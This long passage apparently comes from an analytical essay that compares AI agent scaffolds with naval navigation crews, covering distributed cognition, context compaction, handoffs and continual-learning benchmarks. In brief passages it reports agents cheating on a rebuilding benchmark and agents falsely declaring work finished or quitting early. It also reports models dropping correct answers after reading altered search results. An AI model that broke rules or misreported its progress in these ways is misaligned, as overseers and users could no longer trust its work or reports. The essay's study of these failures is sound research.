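We can use Hutchins's approach without settling this. Magnus and McClamrock (2014), in *Friends with benefits!*, count an activity as distributed cognition if it meets two conditions: the task would count as cognitive if one person did it alone, and the process extends beyond that person. Adding up a bill is such a task, so a person doing it with a cash register qualifies. So does the agent that counts invoices, at least when we treat the manager who uses it as the person. Whether the label applies depends on the task, and applying it leaves open whether the whole has a mind. Magnus and McClamrock say that they sympathize with Vaesen, but that their account works whichever of the two is right.

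Toon (2014), in *Friends at last*, takes Hutchins's computational language more strictly and asks what it implies. In Hutchins's book, Chief Richards orders a sailor named Smith to watch the depth gauge and report when the water is shallower than 20 fathoms. Hutchins calls this the social construction of a daemon, a program that waits for a condition and then acts. He describes the sailors who relay telephone messages as buffers, because they hold a message until the receiver is free. Toon points out that if this is all such a sailor does, a silicon circuit could replace him.

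For the jobs of buffer and daemon, that seems right, and it is why a scaffold can copy so much of a crew's organisation. But Toon also identifies a limit to this copying. A computation works on representations, so calling something a computation assumes that its symbols mean something and doesn't explain how they got their meaning. The digits 040 give the direction of a lighthouse because navigators use them that way. Magnus and McClamrock dispute other parts of Toon's case, particularly his claim that Hutchins's analysis concerns only how a computation is physically carried out. They don't explain where the meaning comes from, and they don't think distributed cognition has to.

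### Hutchins on the person and the room

Hutchins discusses the relation between people and symbols in chapter 9 of *Cognition in the Wild*. In a short guide to that chapter, UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 9*, he says its main claim is that mainstream cognitive science made a serious mistake by assuming that sociocultural systems and the people in them have identical cognitive properties. He writes that this mistake led the field to put symbols inside the head as the basic architecture of thought.

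Hutchins's argument is roughly that a person doing a sum on paper forms, together with the paper, symbols and rules, a system that computes, and that the digital computer copied this system. In a passage Vaesen quotes, he says that the computer "was made in the image of the sociocultural system" and that "the human was remade in the image of the computer". He means that psychologists took the computer as a model of what goes on inside one person, although it was modelled on that whole system. According to Halverson (2002), in *Activity Theory and Distributed Cognition*, Hutchins thinks the standard symbol-processing theory works better as a model of a sociocultural system without its human actor. Bazerman (1996) similarly describes the charge as being that cognitive science had modelled the formal tools that human thinking created rather than the thinking itself.

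Hutchins uses John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, as a compact example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an English speaker who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions for manipulating them. People outside send in symbols that, unknown to him, are questions, and by following the book he sends back symbols that are good answers. Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because the man runs one and still understands no Chinese.

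A common response, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the room and the room as a whole understands Chinese. Cognitive Philosophy's *Human Cognition and the Chinese Room* recounts Searle's answer that the man could memorise the instructions and everything else in the room and still not understand any Chinese, even though the whole system would then be inside him.

Hutchins instead treats the room as a small sociocultural system and concludes that the man and the room have different cognitive properties. This resembles the systems reply but claims less. It requires only that the room can answer questions in Chinese and the man can't do so by himself, and it leaves open whether answering them amounts to understanding. Searle's example of the man who memorises the book doesn't refute this, because memorising it changes what the man can do.

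The corresponding mistake with a scaffold is to see the agent report 37 and conclude that the model can count 2,000 invoices. The model wrote a program and the interpreter did the counting, so the model may not be able to count them itself. The opposite mistake is to argue that the system can't answer questions about invoices because the interpreter has no concept of an invoice.

Searle meant his argument about the man in the room for every digital computer, so it covers the language model as well as the interpreter. Like the man, the interpreter follows instructions exactly and attaches no meaning to them, but the machine that runs the model also follows instructions when it does arithmetic on the weights. If Searle is right, the model understands no more than the interpreter does, however differently the two behave. Hutchins's argument doesn't help decide whether Searle is right, because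 it only warns against inferring a part's abilities from those of the whole, and that warning applies whether or not the part understands anything.

### One vocabulary for people and things

Hutchins's account describes sailors and charts in the same terms, and some critics think this is a mistake. Nardi (2002), in *Coda and Response to Christine Halverson*, writes from activity theory, a tradition going back to the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky that studies how people act on the world through tools. In this tradition, an artefact can carry information and even process it, as a furnace does when it responds to a thermostat, but it doesn't think. Nardi calls treating "non-human cognitive agents" as the same type as human ones "a major category error", because it leaves out interpretation, imagination, awareness and judgement.

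Halverson denies that the shared vocabulary equates people with things. She illustrates it with a telephone hotline at a large company, where a worker called Joan confirms to callers, such as mortgage lenders, that someone is an employee. Her analysis lists Joan, her mouse, the telephone and the computer as agents, and records which representation each one handles, in what medium, and what it does with it. It leaves out Joan's thoughts because an observer can't see them and because it is about how the larger system works, but Halverson doesn't deny that they exist. She adds that the approach has an advantage when work becomes automated. If a simple call one day involved no employee, the same terms would still describe it, whereas an analysis built around an individual would be hard to apply.

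Anyone who describes a scaffold today is in a similar position, and it helps that a designer can follow a figure from a database to a reply without deciding at each step whether the thing that passed it on was thinking. But this ease also makes Nardi's objection worth taking seriously. If a caller said she was from a mortgage lender and then asked what time the employee usually leaves the building, Joan would probably refuse to answer. A record of the ordinary calls would show a name coming in and a confirmation going out. A designer who relied on that record to replace Joan with a database lookup would lose her refusal without ever having seen it. Halverson's method can include such a refusal, but only after someone has observed one.

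Hutchins himself does not think the shared vocabulary covers everything about a sailor. Introducing his chapter on military ranks and identities, he writes that persons can't be described entirely in computational terms, because whom the sailors talk to, and how, depends on their place in the Navy. This point is narrower than Nardi's, since it concerns social life more than awareness. Giere gives the example of the navigator, who has to outrank the people who take the bearings because he must be able to give them orders. A model instance has no rank, even if its instructions call it the navigator. Other instances act on its messages because of their own instructions and the way the software routes the text.

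Hutchins and Nardi agree on more than their dispute suggests. We can use the same vocabulary for every member to trace where a representation goes, but to predict how a member will handle a request nobody planned for, we need to know what kind of member it is.

### Candidates in a scaffold

Giere could write in 2002 that all existing cognitive systems included a human. In the invoice example, that human is the manager. But suppose the agent runs every night, finds the invoices without an order number and emails the suppliers itself. The only people involved are then those who set it up and those who get the emails, and none of them needs to know the figure 37. The possible answers to who knows the result are the model, the user, the whole system and nobody.

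The model can state the answer, explain how the program arrived at it, use it in a further step and answer a question about which supplier is the worst offender. If an employee did all this, we would say she knew the answer. The main doubt is whether the model understands what an invoice is. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside the text. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable, learns the patterns in two people's messages and then impersonates one of them. The impersonation fails when the other person needs help with something the octopus has never encountered.

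In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the numbers inside the model, and when they altered that internal board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model had learned more than which move tends to follow which, which counts against the idea that training on form can only produce surface patterns. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because an internal board that matches the moves still isn't a connection to a physical board or to what players want. Many current models also train on images and on the results of their own actions, so the premise of their octopus argument no longer fits these models neatly.

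The behavioural evidence is also mixed. Several of the models Yang and colleagues tested dropped a correct answer after reading altered search results. People change their minds too when they read something false, so this alone doesn't show that the models never knew the answer. But we usually expect someone who knows an answer to be a little less ready to give it up.

Giere would choose the user, here the manager, as the one who knows the result, and she has a good claim to know it once she has read the agent's reply. A captain usually learns the ship's position from the navigator without plotting it again, and he can still be said to know it. But his trust rests on the navigator's training and record. Vaesen reports that for Giere, knowing a scientific result requires knowing that the method produces such results reliably. A manager who has tested the agent on a batch of invoices with a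 known count meets that standard reasonably well. If she just accepts the first figure she sees and it is correct, she has a true belief, but perhaps only by luck.

If knowing a result requires having both the answer and its grounds, the whole system may be the only thing that knows it. The program defines what counts as a missing order number, the log shows that the program ran on all 2,000 invoices, and the reply gives the total. Katherine Hayles argues along these lines in *Distributing/Disturbing the Chinese Room* (National Humanities Center) that Searle's room can be said to know Chinese, "at least in a behavioral sense". She accepts that this changes the meaning of "know", and counts even the slot in the door as something that cognises. Used this broadly, the word no longer distinguishes a part that could reject a false answer from one that would let any piece of paper through.

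The extended-mind view is stricter, because it counts a notebook as part of its owner's memory only if the owner always has it at hand and trusts it automatically. Toon observes that the bearing takers fail the trust condition, since the plotter sometimes questions their reports. A well-designed scaffold would also fail it, because a retriever becomes less like a trusted notebook as the model checks its results more carefully.

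One answer is that nobody knows the result. Giere's impersonal phrasing fits the nightly agent well: the records indicate that 37 invoices lack an order number, and no one is aware of it. We can still explain why the agent sent 37 emails, because the list in its context had 37 entries. The drawback is that we have to stop using some convenient words, and this answer feels strained when the agent can discuss its own result at length.

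When a user has read the answer and has grounds to trust it, her claim to know the result is the least disputed, and the other candidates matter little. If no one has read it, the main question is whether the model knows the result or nobody does. That depends on a debate about understanding that the present evidence doesn't settle.

### When the comparison needs an answer

Many uses of the crew comparison don't require deciding who knows the result. The clearest example is predicting error rates. If an agent answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and a check catches 60% of the wrong answers, then 20 wrong answers get through. Proving that the model does or doesn't understand invoices wouldn't change any of these numbers. Giere makes a related point when he says that how well a cognitive system does its job is largely a matter for empirical investigation.

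Catching errors depends partly on knowledge, and the false-input test covers the kind of knowledge required. Understanding could still help predict how a model will handle new cases. A model with something like the Othello board inside it may cope better with situations that were not in its training than a model that relies on surface patterns. The designer would still have to test it on unfamiliar cases to find out.

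We have to ask who knows the result when someone uses the comparison to say what a scaffold knew. "The agent knew the invoice was a duplicate and paid it anyway" would be a serious accusation against a clerk. For an agent, the log may show that text in its context identified the duplicate before it made the payment. An investigator can report that and start looking for the fault. Saying that the agent "knew" this adds a claim about the model that the log can't support. The comparison doesn't support claims about minds either. Each sailor already has a mind, whether or not the crew has a group mind, so the crew's success as a system is no reason to expect a mind in a scaffold organised the same way.

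Responsibility also requires a person, but not necessarily the person who knew the result. On the ship, the navigator is responsible to the pilot and the captain for producing positions when they need them. If he fails to look at an open triangle, we blame him for not knowing something he should have known. That judgement depends on his post, his training and his ability to answer for what he did. An AI instance told to act as the navigator has the instructions but none of these. So whoever runs the nightly invoice agent has to decide which person reads the list before the emails go out, or who is responsible if nobody does.

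## What survives when the model's context resets

The nightly invoice agent starts every run with a new context. Suppose it emailed a supplier yesterday about a missing order number, and the supplier replied that the number was on the second page of the invoice. A clerk who had read that reply would remember it. The agent will send the same email again tonight unless the software stored the reply and puts it where the model can read it.

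A context reset resembles a change of watch, when one officer takes over from another while the work goes on. The new officer did not see the last few hours either, but has several ways of finding out about them. A model starting from a new context usually has fewer.

### A change of watch

Seifert and Hutchins note that while a naval vessel is under way, someone keeps a plot of its past and projected movements day and night. They add that navigation teams developed under the need to replace members often, so the work can't depend on one person's memory.

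Under the STCW Code, the international watchkeeping standard for merchant ships, an officer taking over the watch must personally check the ship's position, course and speed, read the master's orders, and find out about traffic, hazards and compass errors. At night, the officer must also wait until their eyes have adjusted to the dark. If the officer on duty is manoeuvring to avoid a danger, the handover happens only after the manoeuvre is over, whereas an AI agent's context window can fill up halfway through a software change.

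The relief, the person taking over the watch, starts with the chart and the log. Near the coast, the relief can check the plotted position in a few minutes by taking a new fix from landmarks. The person leaving can answer questions at the handover and is still aboard if more come up later. The relief has also stood earlier watches and may remember that one of the telescopic sights tends to stick.

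A relieving officer can learn things that nobody wrote down by asking questions. If the gyrocompass wandered by two degrees at 0200 and then settled, the officer on duty may not log it, but will probably mention it when the relief asks whether anything odd happened. After a context reset, an agent has the equivalent of the log, and if it can look at the files it was working on, it also has the equivalent of landmarks. But it normally has nobody to ask about the earlier session and, unlike the relieving officer, has no memory of previous sessions.

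People still lose information at handovers, even with all these advantages. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a routine called I-PASS with junior doctors in nine paediatric training programmes. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the doctor taking over restates what they have heard. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions after the programmes adopted the routine, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8). The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

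The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without randomly assigned control hospitals, so other improvements may explain part of the drop. The programme also changed the training, the written document and the conversation together, so the study can't show how much each contributed. But if even part of the drop came from better handovers, doctors who could talk to each other and remember earlier shifts had been losing important information. The rate wouldn't apply to a ship, where the relieving officer takes over one vessel and anyone can recheck its position.

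In *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares a long job done by its agents to a software project on which engineers work in shifts and each arrives with no memory of the previous shift. Taken literally, this is an ordinary handover, because engineers never remember a shift they didn't work. An agent is worse off because a new instance has no memory of any shift on the project, including those worked by earlier instances of the same model, and it can't ask the previous instance about its work.

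*Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects to the comparison on different grounds. It argues that shifts pass work between equals in the same role, but Anthropic's first session shapes the whole project. This seems right, because the first session writes a start-up script, a progress file and a list of required features, which every later session works from. It is more like a captain writing standing orders than an officer going off watch.

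### From a full window to a fresh session

Suppose the agent adding a spreadsheet export to a reporting program needs several context windows to finish the job. At the start, the user also asks it to leave the invoicing code alone.

A model's accuracy falls as its context grows, even before the window is full and while all the relevant information is still there. Engineers call this context rot, and *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported drops of 13.9% to 85%. Many scaffolds therefore shorten (compact) the context early, although Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, say compaction usually starts when the window is 90–95% full.

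The simplest remedy is truncation, which deletes part of the history. Deleting the oldest messages is risky because the user's request is often among them. Another version removes only old tool results. In the variant that Salle and colleagues tested, the software keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output, and replaces older output with a placeholder. The record of each call stays, so after a search for "monthly report", the model still has the query and can run it again. Anthropic recommends this in its documentation for results that the agent can fetch again.

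The next step up is compaction. The software asks a model, usually the one doing the job, to summarise the work so far, then starts a new context with the standing instructions, the summary and an instruction to continue. According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), this removes 90–99% of the tokens, and a model that summarises the same history twice is not guaranteed to keep the same things. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a summary of Anthropic's advice, says that in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the summary should preserve design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

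An agent can also write notes to a file as it works. It can then record a failed attempt while the details are still in context, and the note stays on disk through any number of compactions. The note helps only if the agent reads it later, so an early version of Anthropic's guide *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends telling each new session to read the progress file, especially its current status and next steps, before writing any code.

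In a 2026 post on harness design, Anthropic distinguishes a full reset from compaction. With compaction, the same agent continues with a shortened history. After a reset, a new agent starts with an empty context and structured handoff notes, which have to contain everything it needs.

If a long session runs to 1.5 million tokens and its handoff notes to 5,000, the notes are about 0.3% as long as the transcript. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is under 4,000 words of notes for a transcript of more than a million words.

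The percentage makes the loss look worse than it is, because much of such a transcript is file contents, search results and test output, which the agent can produce again. A ship's log also holds only a tiny share of what a watch saw and said. The damage comes from losing information that isn't in the notes or recorded anywhere else.

No way of summarising can avoid this completely. *KVMem* (2026) gives the argument in symbols. Because the compaction C shortens its input, some pair of different histories H₁ and H₂ must produce the same summary, so C(H₁) = C(H₂). Suppose that in one history of the spreadsheet job, the user asked for dates in the old format because the auditors need it, and in the other, the user never mentioned dates and the agent picked that format itself. Both summaries read "export works, dates in old format". If the agent later considers changing the format, the right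 decision depends on which history occurred, but the new context is the same either way, so the agent can get both cases right only by luck. A longer summary makes such cases rarer.

A relieving officer with a terse log is in the same position, and can ask.

### What tends to go first

The examples below, from the same job, are invented, but each kind of loss appears in tests or in engineers' reports.

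| What the old context held | On the spreadsheet job | What may happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A prohibition | The user wants the invoicing code left alone | The agent edits the invoicing code |
| The reason for a decision | The agent chose a slow library because the fast one garbled dates | It switches to the fast library |
| A rejected option | Storing finished reports produced out-of-date figures | It tries storing them again |
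| A doubt | One test passed only on the second attempt | It counts the test as passed |
| An exact value | The export fails above 65,536 rows | The notes mention only "large reports" |

Salle and colleagues measured the loss of prohibitions directly. In one of their benchmarks, the agent gets a program it can run but not read, and has to write source code that behaves the same way. The first message states three rules: don't copy the original's code, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The prompt for the summary asked the model to keep constraints. Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93.

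Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out stays out. About 36% of the rules survived ten summaries, whereas fewer than 3% would have if every summary had lost rules at the same rate as the first. The average loss may slow down because the models differ a lot. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 lacked 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

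The study also covered 44 real programming sessions between people and agents, from which a language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction. The next summary dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Language models judged which constraints were lost. One put the overall loss at 19% and a second put it at 24.5%, so the exact figures are uncertain. The gap between the kinds of instruction is probably too large to be an artefact of the judging.

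Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a record of what it was told not to do. After the reset, the model can also tell from the half-built export what the user wanted, but it can't tell from the code that the user wanted another part left alone.

*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression discards numbers, edge cases and exceptions first and keeps the general pattern. In the paper's example, a summary includes the fact that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but omits its measured strength against each one, which is needed to tell them apart.

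Doubts are harder to keep because a summary can repeat a claim without its uncertainty. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after a compaction, the agent can't distinguish its own plans from facts that the environment established. Navigators solved this problem by marking a fix on the chart with a small circle and a position only calculated from course and speed with a half-circle, so the navigator taking over can see how far to trust each one. An agent's summary doesn't include such marks unless a designer asks for them.

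That paper's remedy is to delete summary entries that no tool output or earlier summary supports. This removes false certainty, but it may also remove the reasons behind decisions, which seldom appear in tool output. Most of the 29 compaction prompts it surveys explicitly call for decisions and next steps. Keeping the unsupported entries and labelling them as the agent's own would be closer to how the chart works.

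### What a reset costs

Two groups tested compaction on complete tasks in 2026 and got results that look contradictory.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had taken from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models.

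In web search, one of the three kinds of task, the agent succeeded less often the later the summary came, but in programming it succeeded more often. For programming, Chen and colleagues also ran the agent without a summary, once with the files as the earlier work had left them and once with the original files.

| Share of the run completed before the reset | Search, with summary | Programming, with summary | Programming, current files but no summary | Programming, original files and no summary |
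| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

When the context was reset a quarter of the way through the task, the summary added nothing to what the agent could learn from the files. At three-quarters, the summary added 14 points, while the files made a difference of 56 points. An agent doing a search has few such files to recover from, because most of what it has found is in its context.

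Salle and colleagues let agents run at realistic length and varied the context limit to change how often compaction happened. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs and trained small models. At the lowest limit, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At the highest, they and Claude Opus 4.6 compacted at most about twice. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed between limits, but GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 when it had more room. They ran each setting only twice on a few tasks, so they could have missed a modest effect.

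Differences in test conditions explain most of the conflict. Chen and colleagues cut histories to a tenth of their length even when they were short. Their programming runs averaged only 8,800 tokens, which no ordinary scaffold would compact. They also limited actions so tightly that an agent could fail just because it needed two extra steps to find its place. Salle and colleagues say their benchmarks are well suited to compaction because the goal never changes and progress is saved on disk. Scores stayed level even in runs where the summaries lost rules, because the scores mainly measure whether the product works.

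An agent that loses a rule when its context is compacted also won't necessarily break that rule. Some agents in the rebuilding task did cheat, but they started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't explain why they began.

Crews keep a job going through constant changes of people because the state of the work is on the chart, where anyone can check it against the world. A programming agent's files and tests are a good substitute for the chart, so the comparison holds for the state of its work. It holds for a search agent only if the agent records its evidence and sources as it goes. It fails for instructions and reasons, which files and tests don't contain, unless someone writes them down.

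*LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2024) asked assistants 500 questions about long histories of separate chats with a user, and found that accuracy dropped by about 30% when they had to remember things over sustained interaction. Those systems are two years old, so the figure may no longer apply. The benchmark also tests whether an assistant notices that a later fact replaces an earlier one, which is still worth checking in any scaffold. A progress file may record on Monday that three tests fail and on Tuesday that they all pass. An agent that retrieves only Monday's line will look for a fault that no longer exists, whereas a navigator reads the latest fix as the current one without thinking about it.

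### How the loss shows

The most common symptom is probably repeated work. Among the failed runs that Chen and colleagues examined, repeating finished work was 18.2 percentage points more frequent when the summary had left out something critical. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Mishra-Sharma (2026) had an agent spend several days writing a program that predicts the afterglow of the Big Bang. He advises recording failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. His example is a one-line entry recording that one numerical method couldn't handle the equations and which method replaced it. Without that entry, a later session could spend hours retrying the method that failed.

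Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to build too much at once and run out of context with the work half done. The agent in the next session then had to guess what had happened and spent a long time getting the program to work again. A ship's crew would have delayed the change of watch until the manoeuvre was over. Anthropic similarly had each session work on one feature and leave the code in a state that someone else could take over.

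Other runs stop too early. Later in a project, an instance would see that much of it already worked and declare the job done. In Chen and colleagues' runs that ended early without success, 56.7% of the summaries had presented something tentative as settled, compared with 46.0% in the runs that used up their actions. Anthropic had the first session list more than 200 required features, all marked as failing, so later instances could see what was missing.

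But agents also stop early for other reasons. Anthropic reports that some models start wrapping up as they approach what they take to be their context limit, which it calls context anxiety. Mishra-Sharma describes agents that find an excuse to stop partway through a long task, and recommends repeatedly asking them whether they are really finished. So a designer who sees an agent quit early should read the handoff before concluding that the reset lost something.

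An agent can also reopen a settled decision, though the evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic's software was supposed to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle, but a fault made it do so on every turn. The Latticework (2026), a newsletter discussing the company's account, explains that the model lost its memory of why it had made its earlier choices. In one measurement, Salle and colleagues removed the model's reasoning before it wrote a summary. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse. Reasons seem to matter more for some models than others, or perhaps some models put more of them into the visible part of the conversation.

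### Better records and longer windows

Storing the full session log is one way to recover details that notes leave out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps this log outside the context, where the agent can reread any part of it. It argues that compaction and trimming can't be undone, and that nobody can know in advance which details later steps will need.

Keeping the full log answers the problem of the two histories, since the log differs between them. But Salle and colleagues tried a simple version, saving the whole history to a file and mentioning the file in the summary, and it did no better than an ordinary summary. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. One possible reason is that an agent has to suspect that something is missing before it looks. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that an agent can't detect errors in a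 summary from the compacted context alone. An officer going off watch can mention without being asked that the compass wandered, whereas a saved file doesn't help until the agent opens it.

Software could adapt the last step of I-PASS, in which the receiver restates the handoff. Before a reset, it could start a new instance with only the notes and have it describe what it would do next and what it must avoid. The old instance could then correct the description while it still has the full history. This would restore a little of the conversation that officers have at a change of watch. It would also take up some of the old instance's remaining space, so it has to happen before the window is full.

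Longer context windows make resets rarer, and they tend to come with newer models that need fewer of them. Anthropic's harness for Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed full resets because of the model's context anxiety, but Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem and the resets had become "dead weight". The later harness ran as one continuous session but still relied on compaction. The engineer Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even a million-token window fills up. The 1.5-million-token session would overflow it once. A job that runs for weeks will overflow it many times, and the summary can drop another rule each time.

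Losing the history can also be useful. An officer who has watched a position drift all night may have explained the drift away, while the relieving officer takes a new fix and sees that the bearing lines form too large a triangle. An instance that never read why a test "always fails" may look at the test and find a real bug. Researchers have directly measured how much lacking the history helps a model as a reviewer. But it also leads an instance to reopen good decisions. A scaffold can therefore give the instance that continues the work the full notes, including reasons and rejected options, and give the instance that checks the work only the finished code and the user's original request.

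## Whether experience builds up over a career

A sailor who has plotted fixes for two years is usually better at it than he was in his first week. The nightly invoice agent could keep careful notes for two years and still handle a confusing invoice no better than when it started. Notes carry facts from one session to the next, but getting better at a job also requires working out what to learn from a mistake and applying it at the right moment.

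### From taking bearings to plotting them

Newcomers to a navigation team start with the simpler jobs, which gather data. They later move to the harder jobs, which process that data, and less skilled people take their places. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that sailors move through the jobs in the same order as the information does. A bearing passes from the taker to the plotter within moments, but a sailor takes much longer to move from the first job to the second.

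Having worked as a bearing taker helps a plotter notice a bad bearing and work out what went wrong. If one line on the chart lies almost exactly 10 degrees from where he expected it, and he remembers how easy it is to count from the wrong numbered mark on the scale, he will ask the taker to check the tens digit first. A plotter who had never taken bearings would see the same oversized triangle but have less idea what to ask.

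The experienced sailor also diagnosed the mistake of the novice who had to be back in harbour by 1600 and marked off four hours' sailing from the entrance. The novice knew how to use the dividers and the chart's distance scale. Seifert and Hutchins suggest he had started from a more familiar problem, finding how far the ship is from a given place. Someone who recognises this can explain the missing step, that the four hours must cover both the way out and the way back, instead of only rejecting the answer.

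Seifert and Hutchins write that such teams don't need a match between career and data path, and that the match in this team was apparently not intentional. A navy could train plotters ashore and never have them take a bearing at sea. The team could still plot the ship's position, though it would probably diagnose fewer of its errors. Nobody knows how many fewer, because the study doesn't compare crews with different career paths. A drawback of the overlap is that several people need training in the same job.

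Experience built up over a career is useful for more than catching errors. *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* notes that senior staff can supervise the jobs below theirs, advise on them and take them over, a flexibility one crew badly needed when its compass failed.

### Training successors during the work

A crew trains its replacements while it produces position fixes. If ten people each stay for three years, someone leaves about every sixteen weeks. A school can teach recruits to read a bearing, but generally not how the team works together, so beginners learn that by taking bearings while the ship enters a harbour.

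Crew members can learn from each other's mistakes as well as their own. If the plotter says aloud that a bearing must be wrong by a digit, the bearing taker learns something, and so does everyone within earshot. Seifert and Hutchins add that the person who catches an error gets practice at doing so and may come to understand the system better. Even people who already know the job can learn how to give useful feedback by hearing a colleague correct someone. How much anyone learns this way depends on how much of the others' work they can see and hear.

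Learning from errors isn't automatic. Feedback within the teams was sometimes just a complaint or an appeal to do better, because the person who spotted the error was busy with another part of the fix. Uncorrected errors can become habits. Seifert and Hutchins hope that learning from errors offsets the loss of experienced people, but they know of no way to quantify the trade-offs.

Seifert and Hutchins argue that crews must make errors because some members are still learning the job. That reason doesn't apply to a scaffold, where each new instance starts with the same abilities as the one before it. Models make errors for other reasons, but by default a scaffold doesn't learn from correcting them as a crew does. When a reviewing instance finds a bug and sends the code back, the writing instance fixes it and its context ends. A later writing instance is just as likely to make the same mistake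 unless something outside the instances has changed.

### What changes as a scaffold does more work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents improve with experience, offers a compact way to describe what can change. Call the model's weights θ, everything the harness keeps outside the model s, and the latest experience e. Learning is then an update U:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

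In ordinary use the model's weights, θ, stay fixed, so anything learned has to be stored in s. Sailors have no such division, because doing the job changes them.

A retriever's store is part of s, and it grows as the agent saves more passages. The rule that ranks the passages stays the same unless someone retrains or replaces it. Growth alone can make the results worse. Suppose 0.5% of the other passages score higher than the right one for a certain query. In a store of 1,000 passages, about five rank above it, so a retriever that returns ten will include it. In a store of 34,000 with a similar mix, about 170 rank above it, so the same retriever leaves it out.

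A code interpreter doesn't change with use. It will run the same mistaken calculation the same way a thousand times, and it changes only when someone installs a new version.

Designers therefore have to supply a substitute for experience, either in text or in the model's weights. Text substitutes include notes, short lessons drawn from past jobs, and skills. A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. Zhou and colleagues explain that without a skill, a model tends to work out a long procedure from scratch each time and doesn't do it the same way twice.

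The other substitute is further training. Fine-tuning trains the model again on selected examples, such as records of jobs the agent did well. Online weight updates do this in small steps while the work goes on. Both can cause catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers described in 1989, in which training on new material badly damages abilities the network already had. An agent fine-tuned for months on one supplier's invoices might get worse at everyone else's, whereas a sailor promoted to plotter doesn't usually forget how to take a bearing. *Continual Learning Exam* lists several remedies, including mixing stored older examples into the new training, discouraging changes to the weights that earlier tasks depend on, and training a small added set of weights while leaving the original ones unchanged.

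### Whether agents improve over a series of tasks

A high score late in a series of tasks doesn't show that an agent has learned anything, because it might have scored as well at the start. The scores in *Continual Learning Exam* illustrate this. The exam has 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The agents kept their memories and skills from job to job. The best of 17 set-ups, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it got feedback and a second try after a failure.

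That agent passed 86% of the first assignments but completed all five in only 23% of the jobs. The 23% is cumulative, so it does not by itself show a failure to build on experience. Counting only the jobs that reached each stage, the agent's pass rates were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. These rates do not decline steadily, but they are no clear sign of learning either, since the jobs that reached the later stages were probably the easier ones. The researchers say that isolating retained knowledge would take a matched run in which the agent starts every job with its memory reset.

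*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes that comparison. In one of its six areas, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and prices stored in cents for some products and dollars for others. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. An agent that learns the layout should need fewer queries as it goes. Halfway through, the table names change, so part of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

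The same agent also answers each question without history. The normalised gain is (r₁ − r₀)/(r_max − r₀), where r₁ is the agent's average reward with experience, r₀ is its average reward without experience, and r_max is the highest possible reward. An agent whose average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4 when the maximum is 1 has gained 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, or 25%.

The best result across the six areas was a 25.4% gain, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it maintained itself. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% with its full history and 7.8% with a notepad, although the margins of error were wide. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems, but one such system, Mem0, matched it with GPT-5.4 at 20.2%. An agent can also keep its full history only while that history fits in the context window.

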